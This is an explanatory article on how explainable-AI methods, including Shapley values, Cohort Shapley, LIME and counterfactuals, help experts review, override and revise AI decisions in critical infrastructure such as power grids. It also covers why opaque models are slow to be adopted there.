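# Explainable AI for expert review and correction of AI decisions in critical infrastructure

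## AI decisions in critical infrastructure and how experts review them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods that show people why an AI system produced a given output. In critical infrastructure, it can help a qualified person, such as a grid dispatcher, radiologist or loan officer, who may have to check an AI system's decision and change it if necessary. In *Research and Development of AI Trust and Governance* (2022), Uchida, Kaji and colleagues at Hitachi, a Japanese industrial group that supplies railways and power systems, wrote that XAI sheds light on how an AI system reaches its decisions, "making it amenable to review by experts and, when necessary, revision".

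Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, transport and water. A broad definition also includes health care, finance and public benefits, since a welfare office that mistakenly stops thousands of payments does serious harm even if no equipment breaks.

### Three kinds of output

In December 2025, nine government security agencies, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and switchgear. The guidance, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, defines AI by whether a system produces predictions, recommendations or decisions.

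A prediction is a claim about something not yet known, such as that a transformer will probably fail within a month. It has no effect until a person acts on it. The agencies give the example of a system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. They list the mild risk that a maintenance team might replace equipment too early, but a missed failure would presumably be more serious.

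Some AI systems recommend an action, such as switching a power line out of service to relieve the one beside it, and leave a person to take it. The white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes this kind of decision support for control-room operators, who have to respond quickly when demand or generation changes.

In an automatic action, the AI system carries out its decision itself. Some modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing load. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Hitachi's researchers addressed this risk in their design for a virtual power plant, a group of generating sites that an operator runs as one. Conventional physical models keep the frequency stable,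 and AI chooses which plants to use first.

The same model can be used in any of these ways. A credit model that gives an applicant a 12% chance of default makes a prediction. If a program automatically sends a refusal letter to anyone above a 10% cut-off, that prediction leads to an automatic action. "The AI decided" can therefore describe very different amounts of human involvement.

### Why a trained model does not come with reasons

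A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer has set by working through past cases. In the transformer example, engineers collect records of several thousand units, each listing the unit's temperature, load and age and whether it failed. The computer runs each record in turn through the formula, compares the result with what happened, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the formula gives useful answers for transformers outside the records, even though no one has written a rule about transformers.

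An engineer can read a short formula. In "risk = 0.5 × years of age + 2 × degrees of overheating", each degree adds two points, and the engineer can judge whether that is sensible. Many models in use are too complex to read this way. Even a small neural network with 20 input readings, two layers of 100 intermediate sums and one output has 12,301 parameters, and every reading passes through thousands of them. One parameter may raise the risk score for one transformer and lower it for another, depending on the other readings. Training kept these parameters because together they gave small errors, so no single parameter had to correspond to anything an engineer would recognise, such as a leaking seal.

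In a black-box model, people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. This can be true even when nothing is hidden. An engineer could print out all 12,301 numbers in the model and still not understand how it works.

### What counts as an explanation

Researchers use the word "explanation" loosely. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of studies with human users, defines it as any information that helps people understand the model, which includes general facts about its training data. For expert review, it is more useful to define an explanation narrowly, as an account of why the system produced a particular output.

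An AI decision can be explained in two ways. One is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method generates after the model has made its decision. In the home-loan case that Uchida and colleagues describe, a black-box model scores the applicant, and an XAI method then indicates which factors influenced the score or points to precedents. The other is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough in form that a person can read how it reaches its output. Hitachi's *説明できるAI* (2020), a Japanese feature article whose title means "AI that can explain", makes the same distinction between adding an interpreting function to a black box and building a model to be readable from the start.

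An explanation can also cover one decision ("This transformer scored high because of the gas dissolved in its oil") or a whole model ("Across the fleet, the model relies mostly on age"). An operator, the trained person on duty who runs the system, usually needs an explanation of the decision, while the engineer who approves the model for service needs an explanation of the model. Neither explanation can replace the other. For example, a model that behaves sensibly across the fleet may still have flagged a particular transformer because of a broken thermometer.

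The most important property of an explanation for expert review is faithfulness, meaning that it identifies what actually drove the model's output and not just a plausible cause. Suppose a model has learned that transformers at one substation fail often, and it gives a unit a high score only because it is located there. An explanation that blames overheating would be false, but most engineers would accept it. Post-hoc methods can produce such errors because they approximate the model from outside. Hara (2025), in *Explainable AI and Its Reliability*, reviews research showing that explanation methods may not always be reliable. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's web page for *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, a project with the US Air Force, states that current techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

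Masayoshi Mase, who has worked on XAI at Hitachi for nearly a decade, holds that there is no absolute "correct" explanation and that developers must first decide what the explanation is for. His view is compatible with requiring explanations to be faithful. "Why did this unit score high?" and "What would have lowered its score?" have different true answers, but either can also be answered falsely.

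### The review process in five steps

A full cycle of review and correction runs as follows, with the transformer as the example.

1. The system decides. It gives the transformer an 80% chance of failing within 30 days. The output may be wrong because conditions on the grid have moved away from those in the training data, a problem that engineers call model drift.
2. A method produces an explanation. It attributes the score mainly to dissolved gas. The explanation may be unfaithful, and the real cause may lie elsewhere.
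3. The expert judges. A maintenance engineer looks at the score, the explanation and whatever else is to hand, and forms a view on whether the decision should stand. The characteristic failure is overreliance, which means accepting output that is wrong. (Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting output that is right.)
4. The expert accepts the decision or overrides it. Here a correct judgement can still come to nothing. The engineer may be sure that the alarm is false and have no authority to cancel the planned outage, or an automatic control may have acted already.
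5. The correction may change the model. Developers retrain it on the corrected cases, or edit it directly. The repair can do damage of its own: Uchida and colleagues point out that a retrained model may get inputs wrong that its predecessor got right.

The claim that XAI lets experts correct AI decisions therefore has several parts, and each needs its own evidence. Busy operators might ignore even perfectly faithful explanations. Operators might also catch most errors but have no way to report them to the people who maintain the model.

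Step 3 also depends less on explanation than the field's name suggests. The engineer can send an oil sample to a laboratory. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to validate AI output against other sensors, including the human senses. It is also not obvious what an expert should conclude when an explanation looks odd. Uchida and colleagues concede that XAI outputs do not always match what an expert would expect. When they don't, the model or the explanation method may be at fault, or the model may have found a real pattern that the expert had missed.

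### Overriding a decision and revising a model

An override replaces one AI decision without changing the model. If an engineer cancels an alarm today and the same readings come in tomorrow, the model will raise the alarm again. A model revision changes the model or its constraints, and so alters future decisions.

Hitachi's *Contributions to Realize Trustworthy AI*, from January 2022, describes how a user can revise a model. Hitachi developed a technique that converts a black-box model into a set of simple formulas, each covering one region of the input data. In its example, the model evaluates buildings, and the boundary between two regions falls at 1998. A user who knows that earthquake-resistance standards changed in 2000 can move the boundary to about that year. Hitachi says this is especially helpful when data are scarce, which seems right, because data on a few buildings is weak evidence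 of when a standard changed.

An override in the same setting would have corrected the figure for one building. The revision affects every building from the years in between, including those that nobody has looked at. If the user is mistaken about the standards, the error affects all of them. This is a good reason to let the operator on shift override a decision immediately but require tests before anyone revises the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for sufficient testing outside the live system before an AI system goes into production. Uchida and colleagues propose measuring correct consistency, the ability of successive versions of a model to keep giving correct predictions for the same input. If a new version corrects fifty old errors and introduces fifty new ones on the same cases, its average accuracy doesn't change, but operators who had learned where the old version was weak have to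 learn again.

### Review before action and review afterwards

Experts can review an AI system's output before acting on it, or review the system's behaviour after it has acted. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built its explainable AI (XAI) research programme around one case of each. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data-analysis system and must decide which to report and which to pursue. They also describe an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle, studies an explanation of its behaviour after the mission, and decides which tasks to delegate to it in future.

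Experts can prevent harm by reviewing an AI decision before it takes effect, if there is time. A maintenance forecast leaves days for review, a switching recommendation may leave minutes, and fast automatic control leaves none. Experts can review individual decisions of that last kind only afterwards, and they depend on records to do so. For this reason, CISA and ASD's ACSC want owners to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. Where AI updates control logic on its own, they also ask for points at which a person can intervene, triggered, for example, by a safety threshold.

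One advantage of the later review is that the outcome is often known by then. But if the crew replaced the transformer because of the forecast, nobody will find out whether it would have failed.

### Where the field came from

Some AI systems could explain their decisions before machine learning reached its present success. MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed blood infections, used rules written by people and could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Gunning and Aha recall that such early systems could trace their inference steps, but that the trace often fell short of what users needed and the systems proved too brittle for the real world. The learned models that replaced them performed much better but could not provide such a trace.

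DARPA began planning its explainable AI programme in 2015, briefed prospective researchers in August 2016 and ran the programme from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The programme was intended for people who depend on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions. DARPA defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future.

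*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides, lists six questions that a user might ask an AI system, beginning with "Why did you do that?" and ending with "How do I correct an error?" It also lists six things the user should be able to say once the programme has succeeded. But the last of these, "I know why you erred", covers diagnosing an error, not correcting it. Elsewhere, the slides mark the aim of conveying how to correct mistakes "(perhaps)" and list correctability as an "extra credit" measure of success. The 2019 article still labels correctability "extra credit".

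Industrial firms had more reason to care about repair because their customers had to run the systems. In December 2021, Mitsubishi Electric and the Japanese research institute RIKEN announced a technique for making the rationale of AI-based control explicit, so that customers could deploy it in infrastructure with confidence. Hitachi reported from its earlier XAI work that even when a model was accurate and the company could explain its criteria, customers did not trust it once it gave unexpected results, and they spent a lot of time on countermeasures. Hitachi intended its editable formulas to address this problem. Because the companies were describing their own products, their accounts are better evidence of what industry wanted from XAI than of the results it achieved.

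Hitachi's research group now works from the position that humans are ultimately responsible for decisions, and its ethics committee has also asked for experts to help set an AI system's goals. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise hold humans responsible for physical safety, but they are more cautious about whether explanations equip people to carry that responsibility. They advise infrastructure owners to explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, but note that the tools exist to help AI developers and call it "an open question" whether they would be adequate for operational technology.

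## Why opaque models are slow to enter mission-critical systems

A mission-critical system is one whose failure stops a service or puts people in danger. Hitachi reports growing demand for AI in such systems, from credit screening to infrastructure control, and calls the black-box problem a significant challenge there. Opacity is a common explanation for why utilities and railways hesitate to use AI, and it is correct for some uses. However, many AI projects stall for reasons that have little to do with opacity, and opacity itself has several sources that need different remedies.

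### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as credit scoring and fraud detection. A company or state may keep its algorithm secret. People who deal with the algorithm may lack the technical training to read it. Or the algorithm may be hard for anyone to follow, because of how machine learning works and the scale at which it has to run to be useful.

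If the vendor of the transformer model refuses to disclose the formula, the utility has a contract problem that the vendor could solve immediately by disclosing it. If the utility has the formula but nobody on shift knows any statistics, it needs training or a new hire. If the formula is the network with 12,301 parameters, neither disclosure nor training will make it readable.

Explanation methods mainly address this last problem. They help a little with lack of training, since a ranked list of factors is easier to read than code. They help less with secrecy, because a buyer who cannot run a secret model freely has little chance of testing whether any explanations the vendor supplies are faithful.

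### What opacity obstructs

Safety engineers usually start from a hazard, such as a train crossing a set of points while the points are moving. They derive a requirement from it (no signal may clear until the points are locked), assign the requirement to a part of the design, and record which code implements it and which tests check it. An assessor can then follow the record from any hazard to the code. Regulators in sectors such as aviation built their certification rules around such records.

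An assessor cannot match any part of a trained network to the requirement, because the network's behaviour at the junction comes from all its parameters together. The assessor can run it on a million recorded situations but cannot identify what will make it behave safely in the next one. An explanation of why the signal stayed red in one situation doesn't help much, because the requirement covers every situation.

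DNV (2026), a Norwegian company that assesses industrial risk, adds that one-time assurance is not enough for AI because AI does not operate as a fixed, predictable component. This problem is partly separate from opacity. Freezing a network's parameters does not make it readable, and even a readable model's certification would go out of date if the model retrained itself every week.

Opaque models are also hard to correct after an incident. Suppose a controller shuts down a water main for no good reason. If engineers wrote its rules, investigators can replay the sensor log, step through the program to the faulty line and correct it. If the controller is a neural network, they can replay the log and confirm that those readings trigger the shutdown, but they do not know whether similar readings, such as a slightly lower pressure, would trigger it too. Retraining the network on the readings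 from the incident may fix that case without fixing similar ones.

An attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output, could narrow the search to one sensor. But Hitachi's customers spent a long time on countermeasures even when the company could explain the model's criteria, so knowing why a model produced a bad output is evidently not enough to fix the problem.

Someone also has to answer for the decision. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) notes that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort in a building and may have to explain a failure to tenants or regulators. Commercial secrecy probably does the most harm here, since the manager answers for a formula that belongs to someone else. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even explanations that only approximate the model can help clinicians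 justify decisions they based on it. They can, but a plausible explanation that is unfaithful to the model also makes a decision easier to defend without improving it.

The last obstacle is distrust among the operators on shift. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* states that operators disable a system they do not trust, which makes it useless however well it did in evaluation. The paper asserts this without measuring it, but the claim is plausible, because advice saves time only when checking it is quicker than working out the answer. If an operator has five minutes to relieve an overloaded line, and a tool recommends an unusual switching sequence that takes ten minutes to check by hand, the operator can accept it blind or fall back on a familiar measure. A conscientious operator will usually choose the familiar measure.

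An explanation is one way to make the check quicker. Another is for an engineer to run the recommended sequence through a conventional power-flow calculation, which works out the current in every line from the laws of physics. The result is equally informative whether a neural network or a colleague proposed the sequence.

### How operators work around it

Grid operators already use checks of this kind. *Network Topology Optimisation* (2025), by NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, reviews tools that propose how to reconfigure a transmission network to relieve congestion. According to the review, the mature method is to search for candidate configurations with simplified equations and then validate them with more exact ones. A learned model could take over the search while the validation stays conventional.

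Hitachi's virtual power plant divides work between physical models and AI according to how serious a mistake would be. The physical models keep the frequency stable, and the AI only chooses which plants to use. It learns to choose through what Hitachi calls preference learning, in which residents and municipalities compare operating outcomes and pick the ones they prefer. One town may want cheap power and another clean power. A bad choice would raise costs or emissions, but the physical models would still be there to prevent an outage, so it matters much less that nobody can read the AI's reasoning.

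A drawback of this division is that the AI cannot improve the most important function. The division also works only if the two parts are really separate. If the AI kept choosing plants that respond slowly, the frequency controller would have fewer fast-responding plants to use. Hitachi presents the design as research and gives no operating record showing how often this happens.

Operators at Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, have to keep generation and consumption equal at every moment to hold the frequency at 50 hertz. They correct any gap by activating control energy, the reserve power that the company buys for this purpose. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes how a tool called the Optimizer came to do this job. When the prototype arrived in the control room, the team asked why a machine should suddenly be better at something they had done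 for decades. They hardly used it, partly because using it took so much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. The teams then agreed to try it in earnest. Between January and May 2025, they turned the advisory tool into an autopilot that predicts the imbalance, picks the cheapest offers and activates the energy automatically. Operators regularly check the results.

In Steiner's account, the turning point was a decision to try the tool, and automation removed the extra work that had put people off. Explanations play no part in the account. It probably helped that results are quick to see. Swissgrid measures frequency and imbalance continuously, so operators can judge what the Optimizer did whether or not they understand how it predicts. However, Steiner is a communications manager at Swissgrid, and the autopilot's mistakes are unlikely to appear on a company blog.

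Some control rooms are cautious with AI. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support for transmission operators as still "in its infancy". GridOptions, used at the grid operator TenneT, is one of the first such tools in service. It only proposes plans, and people take every action.

Pursiainen (2026) generalizes these arrangements as "bounded autonomy", in which an infrastructure owner chooses among four modes of human oversight according to the complexity of the task, the level of risk and the severity of the consequences. Pursiainen's argument is mainly about reliability. AI systems can cope with uncertainty that statistics can represent, but they struggle with cascading failures that go beyond their training assumptions. A transparent model trained only on ordinary days would have the same weakness, so some of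 the limits that operators place on AI would remain even if every model were transparent.

### Whether opacity is the main barrier

AI is already widely used in infrastructure. Over 60% of Europe's distribution system operators, the companies that run local grids, use it in core grid operations, according to European Commission Joint Research Centre figures quoted in ATA Insights' *How the EU AI Act is quietly reshaping electricity grids*. ATA Insights lists demand forecasting, predictive maintenance and dealing with customers as uses. AI spreads faster when it is used for prediction than for control. This fits the opacity explanation, but it also fits any other explanation in which mistakes in control do more harm.

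Surveys of utilities point mostly to other barriers. For its *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), the network equipment maker Cisco asked more than 175 decision-makers in 19 countries about their biggest obstacles to adopting AI:

| Obstacle | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity concerns | 41% |
| Technology integration | 39% |
| Legacy infrastructure | 32% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 31% |
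| Complex and separate data stores | 29% |
| Networking and connectivity | 25% |
| Unclear return on investment | 25% |
| Compliance concerns | 24% |
| Budget | 22% |

Explainability is absent from Cisco's ranking of barriers. This could mean that few respondents cared about it or that Cisco did not offer it as an answer, and some respondents may have counted it under compliance. Cisco also sells security and networking products, so a ranking with cybersecurity at the top suits its business. Still, utilities with more AI experience named integration problems more often, including 47% of those with mature deployments. If opacity were the real barrier and integration only an early nuisance, one would expect them to name integration less often.

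Other surveys also found that data and staffing are barriers. National Grid Partners, the investment arm of a British and American utility, surveyed 166 utility leaders in 2025, and Utility Dive reports that 61% worried that a lack of AI talent would hold back their plans. In a 2025 survey of energy leaders published by the oil company ADNOC, 45% named data quality and consistency, making it the second biggest barrier, ahead of cost. *TSO-DSO Challenges & Opportunities for the Digital EU Electricity System* (2025), from the European grid operator associations ENTSO-E and DSO Entity, lists data quality, standardisation and access as the fundamental barriers, although it covers digital replicas of the grid and not AI alone. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) attributes most failed AI projects to a poor match between what a business needs and what its organisation can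 do.

These surveys cover energy companies, so they provide little evidence about railways or air traffic control. They also mostly record the views of executives, and the engineers who write the safety cases might rank the barriers differently. A shortage of trained staff resembles one of Burrell's forms of opacity, but explanation methods do little to fix it.

NESO's review is a better test of whether opacity is the main barrier, because most of the tools it covers do not use machine learning. NESO interviewed nine transmission operators and six vendors. It found partly developed tools running at 13 operators, and one North American tool had saved $100 million in congestion costs. Only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning. The other tools rely on conventional optimisation, whose equations power engineers can look up. If opacity were the main barrier, these tools should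 have moved into control rooms long ago, but they remain in test environments or limited supporting roles. NESO says this is because their interfaces are poor, they do not connect to the systems that operators use to monitor and run the grid, and none can yet handle all the relevant physical limits automatically at scale.

NESO lists limited interpretability as a drawback of machine learning, along with fragility when the network changes and wider errors on unfamiliar data. It also found that, "contrary to assumptions", operators are not apprehensive about AI that helps them with their tasks.

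DNV says that concerns about transparency, governance and confidence in AI outputs are slowing adoption in parts of the energy sector, according to World Oil's *DNV warns AI scaling in energy networks requires digital trust* (2026). OGN News' *Digital trust will ‘unlock’ millions in stranded energy innovation capital* reports the company's view that a lack of "digital trust" keeps technically viable pilots out of full operation and leaves hundreds of millions of pounds of innovation capital stranded. DNV sells assurance, the remedy it recommends. It also defines digital trust as justified confidence that a system will behave predictably, stay under control and serve the public interest, and a fully transparent system could still fail on any of these.

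*Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) reports a survey of practitioners about AI that helps banks analyse information on cyberattackers. Half rated trust in AI recommendations as a major challenge, and 42.9% said the same of data problems. A third were very concerned about regulators' explainability requirements, and another 58.3% were somewhat concerned. The trust and data figures are consistent with 14 respondents, in which case the difference between them would be one person.

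Opacity seems to be a serious barrier to giving AI control over safety functions, where somebody has to demonstrate in advance that the system will behave as intended. But it does not seem to be the main reason most utility AI projects stall. Explaining a tool's output will not help a utility if the tool cannot read live data from the control room.

### Proven accuracy as an alternative to explanation

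The ethicist Alex John London questions the demand for explanation itself. He points out that doctors often cannot give the kind of reasons people expect from experts, such as those a structural engineer can give for the design of a bridge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a plausible theory held that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, and they gave up the theory only after clinical trials showed it was false.

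London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful testing is a better reason to trust a model than a plausible explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because staff can understand it will miss diagnoses it could have made. London argues that regulators should limit each black-box system to the specific tasks for which testing has established its accuracy, and that hospitals should keep auditing it in use.

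This argument applies well to some infrastructure. A utility can compare a demand forecast with actual demand every hour, so it soon learns how accurate the forecast is and seems to have little reason to prefer a less accurate one that comes with an explanation. The argument is weaker for grid control, which is closer to London's example of a bridge than to the example of a hospital. Engineers understand the physics of a power network far better than doctors understand most diseases, so they give up more when they accept an answer without reasons.

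Rare dangerous errors are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system makes dangerous errors at a rate *p*, its chance of making none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3/*n*, so *n* clean trials can rule out only rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 3,000 scans without a miss, a hospital can claim a miss rate below about one in a thousand. A grid operator who wants to show that fewer than one action in a million is dangerous needs about three million clean trials. Those trials must also resemble the conditions the system will face, and operators have the fewest records of the hours before a major blackout.

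*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against autonomous black-box algorithms in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explainability. This distinction seems sensible for infrastructure too, though the harm an error could cause and the time available to notice it matter as much as the system's autonomy.

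### Adoption ahead of safeguards

Infrastructure operators may be becoming less cautious about opaque models even though the obstacles to using them remain. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can safeguard against the risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to many cyber threats that they still struggle with. They consider the stakes higher this time because a failed AI control system could cut off power or water.

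Industry sources describe the same trend. In a March analysis of survey results, S&P Global (2026) found that energy companies had invested in autonomous AI faster than other industries and put more emphasis on uses that need little or no human intervention. They did so even though they expected only 43% of the past year's AI projects to pay off within 12 months of launch. Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, reports in *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) that early adopters are putting AI controllers directly into operations, and that chief executives, boards and investors are pressing for more.

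Control rooms can be slow to adopt AI by the standards of the software industry and still adopt it faster than it can be made safe. Pendleton and his co-authors also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They want safeguards now, before AI becomes so entrenched that fixing problems is prohibitively expensive. When a utility buys a system, it should therefore settle what operators will be able to see, check and override, while it still has staff who know how to do the job without the system.

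## Explaining a single decision: input scores, counterfactuals and evidence for each option

A utility that cannot interpret a model's internal workings can still run it on altered inputs and see how the output changes. Most post-hoc explanations of a single decision summarise the results of many such runs. Some give each input a score, others describe a change that would have reversed the decision, and a newer approach sets out evidence for and against several options. A reviewer needs to know how a method works before relying on it, because two methods can rank the causes of the same alarm in opposite orders even when both are computed correctly.

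### Shapley values

Many attributions use a rule from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's earnings fairly when the amount each member adds depends on who has already joined. Researchers apply the rule to a prediction by treating the inputs as the team members and the prediction as the earnings.

Suppose a simple model predicts the risk that a power transformer will fail from two inputs: whether the oil temperature is high and whether dissolved gas is high. It predicts a risk of 2% if neither is high, 6% if only temperature is, 10% if only gas is, and 30% if both are. The predicted risk is therefore 28 percentage points higher for a transformer with both signs than for one with neither. An attribution must divide those 28 points between the two inputs.

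The shares depend on which reading one adds first. Starting from 2%, high temperature adds 4 points and high gas then adds 24. In the other order, gas adds 8 and temperature adds 20. Shapley's rule is to average over the orders:

| Order | Temperature adds | Gas adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 6 − 2 = 4 | 30 − 6 = 24 |
| Gas first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Average | 12 | 16 |

On their own, the two signs would add 4 and 8 points. The other 16 points appear only when both signs are present, and the average splits those points equally between the two signs.

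For a model with *d* inputs, the score of input *j* is

φ<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> (|*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!) × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*))

Here *S* runs through every set of inputs that leaves out *j*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half.

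*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) lists the four conditions that only this formula satisfies. The scores must add up to the whole difference. Two inputs that always add the same amount must get the same score, and an input that never adds anything must get zero. If two models are added together, each input's score in the combined model must be the sum of its scores in the two models. The last condition is more debatable than the others, but it is convenient for models that average many decision trees.

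With 20 inputs, there are 524,288 possible sets *S* for each input, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of them. SHAP, the popular software that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, includes a sampling method that works for any model (KernelSHAP) and a fast method for models built from decision trees (TreeSHAP).

### Cohort Shapley and impossible cases

The formula does not specify how to evaluate a model with only some of its inputs. A two-input model cannot run on one input, so the software has to substitute a value for the missing one. The calculation above takes that value from a transformer with neither sign.

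Borrowing readings in this way can create cases that could not exist. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) give the examples of a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic, and a person who left high school before being born. The training data contained nothing like these cases, so the model's output for them is unreliable and may be meaningless. Mase and colleagues think users cannot trust an explanation that depends on such outputs.

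Masayoshi Mase of Hitachi and his co-authors at Stanford University designed Cohort Shapley to use only observed records. For each set of inputs, the method averages the model's outputs for the records that resemble the case on those inputs. These averages replace *v*(*S*) in the formula. For a yes-or-no input, a record resembles the case if it has the same value. For a measurement such as temperature, a subject expert has to decide how close the two values must be.

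Suppose the utility has records of 100 transformers. Eighty show neither sign, none is hot without gas, 10 have gas only and 10 have both. The average risk is (80 × 2 + 10 × 10 + 10 × 30) / 100 = 5.6%, and this is now the starting point. All the hot transformers also have gas, so their average is 30%. The 20 transformers with gas average (10 × 10 + 10 × 30) / 20 = 20%. For a transformer with both signs, the calculation becomes:

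| Order | Temperature adds | Gas adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 30 − 5.6 = 24.4 | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| Gas first | 30 − 20 = 10 | 20 − 5.6 = 14.4 |
| Average | 17.2 | 7.2 |

Temperature now ranks well ahead of gas, although the model and the transformer are the same. The change in starting point from 2% to 5.6% did not cause the new ranking. Mase and his co-authors also describe a variant of the ordinary method that uses every record in turn as the baseline. On these 100 transformers, this variant also explains the rise from 5.6% to 30%, but it gives temperature 11.6 points and gas 12.8. Gas still comes first because the variant, like the ordinary method, relies on the model's output for a transformer that is hot but has no gas.

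With two inputs, the ranking depends only on which one has the higher value when it comes first. The original calculation compares 6% for a transformer that is only hot with 10% for one that only has gas. Ten records bear on the 10%, but none bears on the 6%. If training had happened to produce 12% instead of 6%, temperature would have scored 15 and gas 13, and the utility could not have used its records to tell whether 6% or 12% was better.

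From the scores of 12 for heat and 16 for gas, a reviewer can conclude that, under the model's formula, gas accounts for more of the difference between this transformer's score and that of a transformer with neither sign. From 17.2 for heat and 7.2 for gas, the reviewer can conclude that, across the fleet, learning that a transformer is hot shifts its expected score more than learning that it has gas. Neither pair shows whether heat causes failures or how cooling the oil would change the score. To see the effect of cooling on the score, the engineer can run the model with normal temperature and high gas, which gives 10%, a drop of 20 points.

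Cohort Shapley also has drawbacks. Some cohorts contain only a few records, which makes their averages unreliable. Two closely related inputs can share the credit and both look unimportant. The method can also give a score to an input the model does not use, if that input is correlated with one it does use. This is a problem for a maintenance engineer who wants to know what drove the output. Mase and colleagues warn against advising a loan applicant to change something the model ignores.

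The same property is useful to an auditor looking for discrimination. Mase and his co-authors analysed 5,278 criminal defendants whom COMPAS, a proprietary tool, had rated for their risk of reoffending. Although the tool does not use race, race received a positive score for every Black defendant's prediction and a negative score for every White defendant's, because it is correlated with inputs the tool does use. The researchers concede that the data are probably inadequate for judging COMPAS. But they had no access to the tool and needed only its predictions, so outsiders can use Cohort Shapley to learn something about a model that its owner keeps secret.

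Explanations should sometimes include unobserved cases. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) also objects to synthetic inputs, but notes that methods which use them serve a different purpose, understanding the model across all possible inputs. An engineer deciding whether to approve the transformer model needs that understanding. If a cooling fan fails on a healthy transformer, the utility will have its first hot transformer without gas, and the engineer would want to know beforehand that the model will give it 6%.

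### LIME and saliency maps

LIME (2016) explains a model's prediction for one case by fitting a linear formula to the model's behaviour on similar cases. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits the formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then reports the formula's coefficients as scores.

The transformer example has only four possible cases. If LIME weighted them equally, it would give temperature 12 and gas 16, the same as the first Shapley calculation. If it gave no weight to the most distant case, the transformer with neither sign, the scores would be 20 and 24. These add up to 44, more than the 28-point difference, because each measures the effect of removing one sign while the other is still present. Both answers are reasonable, and which one LIME gives depends on how the user defines "nearby".

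LIME can also give different scores when run twice on the same case, because it relies on random sampling. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists this instability among LIME's drawbacks and finds SHAP more stable in its own comparison.

Saliency maps apply attribution to images, such as an X-ray or a drone photograph of an insulator, by highlighting the pixels that matter most to the classification. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Other kinds process the gradient further, often to make the map look cleaner. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

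### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have flipped the decision. Suppose the utility takes a transformer out of service if its risk is 15% or more. The transformer with both signs has a 30% risk, so it must come out. Its risk would have been 10% with normal temperature, or 6% with normal gas, so either change would have kept it in service. Both counterfactuals are correct, because each changes one reading and neither change is smaller.

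Mase and colleagues compare this to explaining a lost election. If a candidate lost by 10,000 votes and one issue reduced her total by 11,000, it seems fair to blame that issue. But if there were ten such issues, it is less clear that the first one is "the reason". In some models, changing any of the inputs could have reversed the decision.

The answer also depends on the threshold. If the utility took transformers out of service at 8%, a normal temperature would no longer keep this one in service, and normal gas would be the only single change that did. At 5%, both readings would have to change. When the inputs are measurements, somebody also has to decide how many degrees of temperature are equivalent to a given amount of gas before any change can be called the smallest.

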